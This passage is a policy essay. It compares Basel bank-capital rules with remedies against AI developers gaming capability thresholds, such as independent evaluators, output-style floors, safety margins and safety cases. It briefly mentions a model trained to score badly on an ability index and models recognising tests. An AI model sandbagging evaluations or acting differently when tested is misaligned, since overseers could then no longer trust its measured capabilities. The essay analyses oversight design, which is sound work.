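Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. The worst 2.5% of a 250-day year is only about six days, and a single huge loss among them can greatly change the average. The Committee therefore still counts the days on which losses exceed VaR, so supervisors base capital on expected shortfall but test the model mainly with VaR.

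Supervisors now approve risk models separately for each trading desk to make the models harder to misuse. Each desk must pass its own backtest, and the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model must be close enough to the desk's own figures. The two sets of figures should differ if the model leaves out a risk that the traders are taking.

Many banks have decided that these models are not worth the effort. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that temporary relief from the European Commission had done little to encourage their use. In November, risk managers expected a reform inspired by the American proposals to produce only a small increase in use, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). Banks that use the standard method can't game a model, but supervisors lose the information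 a good model would have given them.

### Saving capital for a downturn

Basing capital requirements for trading on data from periods of financial stress made them less procyclical. For lending, Basel III introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, which national authorities can raise during a credit boom and lower when conditions worsen. It normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

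Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and must hold capital equal to 8% of them, plus a buffer of 2.5%. It holds capital of 105 and then loses 25 in a recession, which leaves 80. If the authorities keep the buffer in place, the bank must either shrink its risk-weighted assets to about 762 to meet the full requirement or accept limits on dividends and bonuses. If they release the buffer, the bank can keep the original 1,000 of assets, because 80 meets the 8% minimum.

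The Committee gave authorities a guide for when to build the buffer. They compare the amount of credit in the economy, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-term trend. If the ratio is g percentage points above trend, the suggested buffer is

2.5% × (g − 2) / 8

for a gap between 2 and 10 points. Below 2 points the suggestion is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. A gap of 6 points, for example, gives 1.25%.

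The guide can mislead because a long boom raises the trend itself. In Britain, borrowing before 2008 kept the trend so high that the guide still indicated a buffer of zero a decade later. The Bank of England chose to build a buffer anyway. An authority that followed the guide mechanically might also raise capital requirements in a recession. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina found in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011) that the credit gap tends to be high when growth is low, partly because GDP falls faster than outstanding loans.

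The first real test came in March 2020. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero and said that this could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero. Hong Kong had already lowered its buffer the previous autumn and now cut it again, from 2% to 1%. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release. Germany had announced a small buffer but cancelled it before it took effect.

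Lending held up well in many countries, but governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting incomes, so it is hard to know how much the buffers contributed. Spain provides better evidence. From 2000, a similar scheme required Spanish banks to set aside extra reserves in good years. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues, 2017) compared banks with different reserves. In the crisis, each additional percentage point of capital increased credit to companies by about 9%, and those companies were more likely to survive. But the reserves were much too small for Spain's property crash.

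The main lesson many authorities took from 2020 was to stop relying on anyone to identify a boom in time. Britain now aims for a buffer of 2% when risks are neither high nor low, so that it has something to release even if a crisis comes without warning.

### Giving every bank the same disaster

Two banks can each have plenty of capital and still fail together because they own the same assets. In a supervisory stress test, regulators estimate how a group of banks would cope with the same hypothetical disaster, such as a severe recession with falling house prices. The Federal Reserve ran the best-known early test on 19 large American institutions in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in extra capital. The results reassured investors, partly because the government had promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise.

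When regulators give every bank the same test, they can also miss the same risk at every bank. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term interest rates stayed or fell close to zero. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. It had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's test, but a test based on those scenarios would have been a poor way to detect the risk from rising rates.

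Banks learn from repeated stress tests. In their 2015 paper *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that a bank's projected losses in one year's test were a good guide to those in the next. A bank that can predict its result can adjust its assets to suit the test.

Banks also change their lending in response to stress tests, which may be what regulators want. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the tests moved lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans. Smaller banks that did not take the tests gained market share in those areas. The tested banks probably became safer, but some of the risk may just have moved to other lenders.

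For years the Federal Reserve kept much of its stress-test method private. It feared that banks would otherwise choose the assets its models treated most leniently, and that they could all end up holding the same ones. But *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, 2023) showed that secrecy can also lead a bank to avoid an investment that would be good for society, because the bank doesn't know how the test will treat it.

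The Federal Reserve has now chosen to make its stress tests more open. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that its board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) wants to make the tests more accountable and the resulting requirements less volatile. But averaging also weakens the response to new danger. If a bank's projected losses double from one year to the next, its average rises by only half at first.

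### Complicated rules and crude ones

By 2012 Haldane, the Bank of England official who had tested the leverage ratio, was warning that the rules had become too complicated. He counted 30 pages in the first Basel Accord, 347 in Basel II and 616 in Basel III. The American proposals of March 2026 are more than 1,800 pages long.

Two of Behn's coauthors, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, made a similar criticism in 2015. They accepted that Basel III's individual measures might make sense but thought the added complexity was unlikely to make the financial system more stable. They preferred simpler, more transparent rules. They also pointed out that only large banks could afford to comply with the model-based rules, and that these rules then let those banks expand.

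Complex rules can invite gaming because every new category creates a boundary, and a bank can gain by placing an asset on the favorable side. Complexity also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Its effect on gaming is difficult to measure, though, because regulators usually add rules after finding that banks have exploited the old ones, so a longer rulebook may be partly a consequence of gaming.

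Crude rules cause problems too. Under the first Accord, every ordinary company had the same risk weight. If a sound company paid 4% interest and a shaky one 7%, a bank that cared mainly about its return on capital would prefer the shaky one. Regulators allowed models in part to correct this. The models do contain real information about risk, since banks in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier.

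The American proposals are meant to keep some of this information without the models. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that a large bank could use a risk weight of 65%, instead of the present standard 100%, for a company that its own rating system classed as investment grade, meaning relatively unlikely to default. On a $100 loan, the bank would need $5.20 of capital instead of $8. Its rating system would have to meet standards, but the bank would still be judging the borrower, and it would have a strong reason to rate doubtful companies just above the investment-grade cutoff.

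### Where the final Basel III rules stand

Almost nine years after the Basel Committee agreed the final rules, the three main Western jurisdictions apply them differently.

| | Lending and operational risk | Trading | Output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposal of March 2026 would remove internal models for the largest banks | Proposal would keep models, with prior approval | None proposed |
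| European Union | In force since 1 January 2025 | From 1 January 2027, with three years of relief | In force, rising in stages to 72.5% |
| United Kingdom | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for internal models | From 1 January 2027, rising in stages until 2030 |

Bowman told Congress on the first of the month that the US Federal Reserve should vote on the final rule before the end of December (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The proposal removes models for lending and operational risk, so an output floor would matter only for trading. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that regulators rejected a floor there. For the first three years, a trading desk whose model failed to explain its profits and losses would face no automatic increase in its capital requirement.

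A 2023 version of the American rules would have raised large banks' core capital requirements by about 16%. The agencies estimate that the new Basel rules alone would raise requirements by 1.4%. Combined with the changes to the surcharge and the stress tests, the new rules would lower requirements by about 4.8%. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 effort as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the new proposals.

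**European Union.** The European Commission postponed the trading rules twice, then adopted temporary changes to them on 4 June 2026. The changes include a multiplier that, according to the banks' lobby group AFME (2026), cancels out increases in banks' trading requirements until the end of 2029. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had three months to object, or six if they asked for more time. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* justifies the relief as necessary for a level playing field with foreign competitors. In *Europe's next chore*, Wilkes (2026) writes that by late May the American rejection of the output floor had also left the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor.

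**United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published its final rules in January 2026. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) explains that the regulator had delayed them by a year because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would act and wanted to protect competitiveness and growth. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) gives the later date for trading models, and PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*, a guide for banks, gives the schedule for the floor.

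## Which remedies could work for AI thresholds?

Outside inspection and minimum safeguards have the most support for use on AI thresholds among the remedies bank regulators tried. Most of the others would need changes first, because AI developers differ from banks in ways that affect how easily a developer could game a rule.

### How an AI developer differs from a bank

A developer can understate a capability test score more easily than a bank can hide a loan. A bank's accounts have to balance, and most entries also appear in someone else's books, where an auditor can check them, but a test score doesn't have to agree with any other number. Training compute is easier to check than capability because it leaves records of chips, electricity and rented servers.

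A bank's share and debt prices change daily as investors reassess its risk. Mehta (2026) wrote in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI developers face no such pressure. That became less true when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). But shareholders bear little of the harm from a misused model, so they may welcome a determination that allows an early release. The listing makes gaming thresholds harder mainly through the threat of lawsuits.

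AI capability also mostly rises, whereas credit booms end, and this limits the reward for gaming a threshold. A bank can profit from a low risk estimate throughout a calm decade. A developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold gains less time, because its next model will probably be more capable and harder to misjudge. However, even a few months can be valuable in a close race.

Because catastrophes are rare, AI thresholds are easier to game: there may never be an outcome to check a developer's judgement against, as there is when a bank compares its value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with its actual losses. However, evaluators can retest an old model with better methods, which is impossible for a bank's position in 2007.

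Finally, a central bank can limit the damage from failing banks by lending to them, but nobody could recall a stolen model or an engineered virus. This difference probably has little effect on the incentive to game the rules, because outsiders bear much of the loss in both industries. But a penalty imposed after an AI disaster comes too late, so an AI remedy has to catch errors before they cause harm.

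### Minimum safeguards whatever the tests say

An AI version of the output floor might apply to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or that scores above a set level on a broad index of ability. The developer would have to screen for biological and cyber misuse, monitor the model's internal use and protect the model from criminal hackers. The developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities could add to these safeguards but never remove them.

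A floor reduces what a developer can gain from a low result. In the earlier calculation, declaring a crossing cost 100, and the penalty for a false denial had to exceed 1,000. If the floor requires the developer to spend 60 of that 100 whatever the result, a false denial saves only 40, and the penalty has to exceed only 400.

Compute is easy to measure, but a fixed limit soon goes out of date. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. A developer could then match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and with 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Those models would still score high on an index of ability. A developer could train a model to do badly on the index, but customers would notice if it also did badly at useful work. A rule that required the safeguards when either measure was high would be harder to avoid than a rule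 that used only one.

The main drawback is that some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need. A very demanding floor would also give developers little reason to test carefully. Critics raised a similar objection to the bank version.

Anthropic already has a partial floor, since it requires ASL-3 protections for any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "High" cyber risk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. The law provides less of a floor. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both have compute triggers, but these mostly require developers to assess, document and report. New York's RAISE Act also relies on documents that developers write themselves. The nearest legal equivalent to a floor is the set of basic security requirements that companies accept for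 most covered models when they sign the EU Code, though they still choose most of their safeguards against misuse.

### Testing old determinations again

To backtest a developer's threshold determinations, an outside body could pick five past ones at random each year and re-test those models with the best current methods. It would record a miss if a model was above the threshold and the developer could have discovered this with the tools of the time. The second condition avoids punishing developers for not using techniques that nobody had invented, but developers could dispute whether it was met.

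Five determinations provide little evidence of whether a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer misses 10% of dangerous models and a careless one misses 30%, and that all five models were dangerous. If at least two misses bring a penalty, the careful developer has an 8% chance of receiving it and the careless one a 47% chance. If the penalty instead requires at least four misses in 15 such determinations over three years, the chances are 6% and 70%. But a careless developer could release many models during the three years it takes to gather that evidence.

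The Basel penalty was weak partly because it multiplied the figure the bank had reported. An AI penalty should not depend on the developer's estimate. After too many misses, for instance, a developer could be required to treat every new model as above the threshold until an outsider agreed that it was not. At the 10% chance of discovery used earlier, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a false denial that saves the developer $100 million, but SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

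No developer faces such a scheme yet. The closest example is METR's November review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, which found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. Anthropic had agreed to the review, and no penalty depended on the result. In Europe, OpenAI has committed to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, but it conducts these reviews itself.

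### Smaller steps and wider margins

Begley and colleagues found that banks behaved differently on either side of a penalty line, which is a reason to avoid imposing every requirement at a single threshold. A developer could start keeping detailed records at the first level of capability, add monitoring at the next, then restrict access, and stop further training only at the last. If each level adds a cost of 25, instead of a single threshold imposing the full 100, the penalty needed to deter a developer from falsely denying that it has reached any one level falls from 1,000 to 250.

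Splitting a threshold into steps is less useful against a developer that understates capability by a wide margin, since it could still avoid the full cost of the safeguards. Some safeguards are also hard to introduce in steps. For example, a quarter of the protection needed against state-backed thieves may stop none of them. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are a simple version of this remedy, and the EU Code also requires tiers.

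A safety margin deals with uncertainty in the measurement. Under one possible rule, a model counts as below a threshold only if the whole plausible range of its results is below it. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning, this rule would put Claude Opus 4 above the 70% threshold, because its range reached 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4 below it. That matches the safeguards Anthropic chose for the two models.

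This rule gives developers a reason to do better research. With about four times as many participants, the margin of error for Opus 4 would halve to 6.5 points. If the score stayed at 63%, the top of the range would be 69.5%, and the developer could clear the model. But the range accounts only for chance differences in who took part. If testers gave participants a badly prompted model, the result would be precise but too low. The EU Code calls for a safety margin but lets companies choose its size.

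### Evaluators the developer neither picks nor pays

The best evidence about independent evaluators comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues moved a random group of plants to a new system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, auditors were assigned to plants at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors under the old system often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

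The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than measuring what a model can do. Even so, critics of AI thresholds worry that a paid assessor will report a number just on the convenient side of a threshold, and the experiment addressed that problem.

An AI version would need a regulator to assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers. Current arrangements don't go that far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups that OpenAI selected to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

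Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

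Evaluators' access may matter as much as who pays them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before talking substantively with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

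Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about the scope of their pilot. Apollo had announced a four-month project for six people, covering training, evaluations and internal use, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside researchers said the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

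OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication could help attackers, but for a disputed determination it would mainly delay bad news. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the project and its choice of groups but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

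SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. The EU Code generally requires external evaluation, with exceptions, but the developer selects the evaluator. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can test a model or appoint its own experts, and since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce this. Of these rules, the AI Act comes closest to the Gujarat system. In California, OpenAI has backed two bills, one on independent assessments and one on standards for auditors (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

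Random assignment also needs a large pool of evaluators, and few groups have the necessary skills. If the same two or three groups assessed every developer, they would miss the same kinds of problems at all of them.

### Publishing the risk without an automatic penalty

German banks estimated the risk of default more accurately for loans where the estimate didn't affect the capital requirement. This supports separating the description of a risk from the consequences of that description, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports. A rule could require a developer's staff to publish their best estimate, with a range, and a different group to decide on safeguards later, using other evidence as well.

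The separation would never be complete, because staff would know that a high estimate could alarm investors or lead the other group to delay a release. If that group could ignore the estimate, the developer might describe a serious danger accurately and do nothing about it. The German data show that consequences distort estimates, but not that honest estimates make anyone safer. SB 53 takes a small step toward such a separation. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't set a level at which they must stop.

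### A Basel III for AI

Mehta combines several of these remedies in a system for AI models that developers use internally, which are the models existing rules cover least. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law, covers OpenAI's released models but only some of the risks from internal use. Under Mehta's plan, a government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialists with prepared responses. Three measures would determine each model's "buffer" of extra testing, audits and restrictions.

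Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the compute used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

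CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α).

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence, and α is a weight for access. α ranges from 0.2 for ordinary outside access to 1 for full access to the model's internals. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and on long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for it.

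Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research assistant trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is probably 0.70 but could be 0.85, and its reach is probably 0.15 but could be 0.25. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper estimates, which give 6.4 × 10^25, so a developer that reveals too little for a precise estimate faces stricter rules.

| Measure | Hypothetical model | Illustrative limit | Result |
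|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10^25 | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25 | Strictest tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The developer would have to restrict the model's network access, block it from writing to production software, stop adding users and arrange an independent evaluation.

The testing measure shows how a developer could game such a system. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those hours came from the company's own team and are weighted at only 0.3 for independence. The model needs another 412 weighted hours to reach 1,000, which the same team could add by working about 1,373 more hours. Ten people could do that in less than four weeks by repeating attacks already known to fail. The model would then pass this part of the assessment although nobody had learned anything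 new about it. Mehta suggests discounting duplicated work, but then someone has to judge which attacks are new.

Mehta expects gaming and borrows several defenses from Basel. Evaluators would assign A and R from standard tables. Developers would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one so outsiders could see any gap, and auditors could penalise serious misreporting. A low score for either testing or robustness would raise the requirements, so a developer couldn't save money by testing less. Most of these defenses depend on outsiders having good access, which the evaluators at OpenAI are currently arguing about.

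A more basic problem is that ECAR measures a model's autonomy relative to the industry's leader. If a competitor released an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy score of Mehta's example model would halve from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its ECAR would drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the strictest tier even though the model itself hadn't changed. Mehta considers this rescaling appropriate for a system that monitors the whole industry, but it would loosen safeguards in a race. A fixed scale would avoid the problem.

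For the countercyclical part, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. It would track how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers was rising, how quickly models were improving on standard tests of agents, and whether any had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. A coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how far to tighten the rules, as bank authorities can with the credit gap. Mehta gives no formula for combining these inputs and doesn't say what level of the index should trigger action.

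Requirements would tighten when progress sped up and relax when it slowed. Tightening makes sense because developers have less time to understand each model. Relaxing is harder to defend, since a model that has stopped improving can still do everything it could do before. Mehta defends it partly on political grounds, arguing that rules that sometimes ease are more likely to survive a change of government. One compromise would be to relax only the measures that address the speed of progress, such as a minimum wait between models, and keep the safeguards that address what a model can do.

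Anthropic did something like countercyclical tightening on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the pause was voluntary and did not bind Anthropic's competitors.

Mehta also warns that the scheme could give false assurance. Critics might object that its measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and that it imports "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that made the bank rules work. Mehta replies that pilot exercises should calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong. Until someone runs those exercises, the objection is strong. The figure of 588 hours is less precise than it looks because it depends on weights that Mehta calls "illustrative placeholders".

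### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For a biological threat, a developer might argue that its model can't guide a novice through laboratory work, that filters would block most attempts anyway, and that staff would notice the rest. The developer would need separate evidence for each claim.

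This removes the single number that a developer could optimise against, and critics can see which claims to challenge. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* takes this form. It makes eight claims, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

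In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the documents for each frontier reinforcement learning run must cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

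The guidelines also include checks on the people who write the argument. Another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims, and the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run take it into account. OpenAI was reportedly still putting these measures into practice.

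Motivated reasoning could still enter at several points. The team chooses which claims to make and can keep looking for evidence until the argument seems convincing. The dissenter works for the same managers. The leaders with vetoes share an interest in releasing products, so their three vetoes may provide less protection than three independent ones would. For example, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the July attack, two employees warned executives by email about weak security around the company's models. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates.

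A dissent report also requires people who feel free to dissent. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety case program. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They are not neutral, having just lost their jobs, but they knew the program from the inside.

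Anthropic moved in the same direction in February, when it recommended that the industry rely on strong arguments for safety instead of fixed safety levels. It admitted that "one actor’s view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. Developers could partly address this by deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning about that question as an advantage of risk thresholds. A developer could also write down, before testing, which results would make it abandon its safety argument.

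Outsiders could then test the argument itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This seems more promising than either remedy alone, because the developer has to state exactly what it relies on and someone else decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

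Almost all the evidence comes from other industries. The remedies below are ordered by how directly that evidence bears on them, not by how much good they could do.

| Rank | Remedy | Closest evidence | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside evaluators whom the developer neither picks nor pays | The Gujarat experiment; European inspections that raised banks' measured risk | Access, and too few skilled evaluators |
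| 2 | Minimum safeguards | A floor directly reduces the gain from a low result; Anthropic already applies one | Triggers may go out of date |
| 3 | Disclosure without automatic consequences | German banks' estimates were more accurate when they didn't affect capital | Nobody may act on the disclosure |
| 4 | Smaller steps | Banks behaved differently on either side of a penalty line | Some safeguards don't divide |
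| 5 | Re-testing with penalties | Banks with more to lose from another exception had fewer | Too few determinations |
| 6 | Safety margins | Statistical reasoning, and one small trial | Margins miss weak elicitation |
| 7 | Safety cases | Long use in other industries | The developer writes the argument |
| 8 | Countercyclical requirements | Spanish banks with larger reserves lent more in the crisis | Capability doesn't fall when progress slows |

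A government could test the first remedy directly by repeating the Gujarat experiment. It would assign independent evaluators to a random half of the determinations that developers make over the next few years, re-test all the models later, and compare error rates between the two halves. With about a dozen developers, only a large difference would show up clearly, but the difference between the auditors' results in Gujarat was large.
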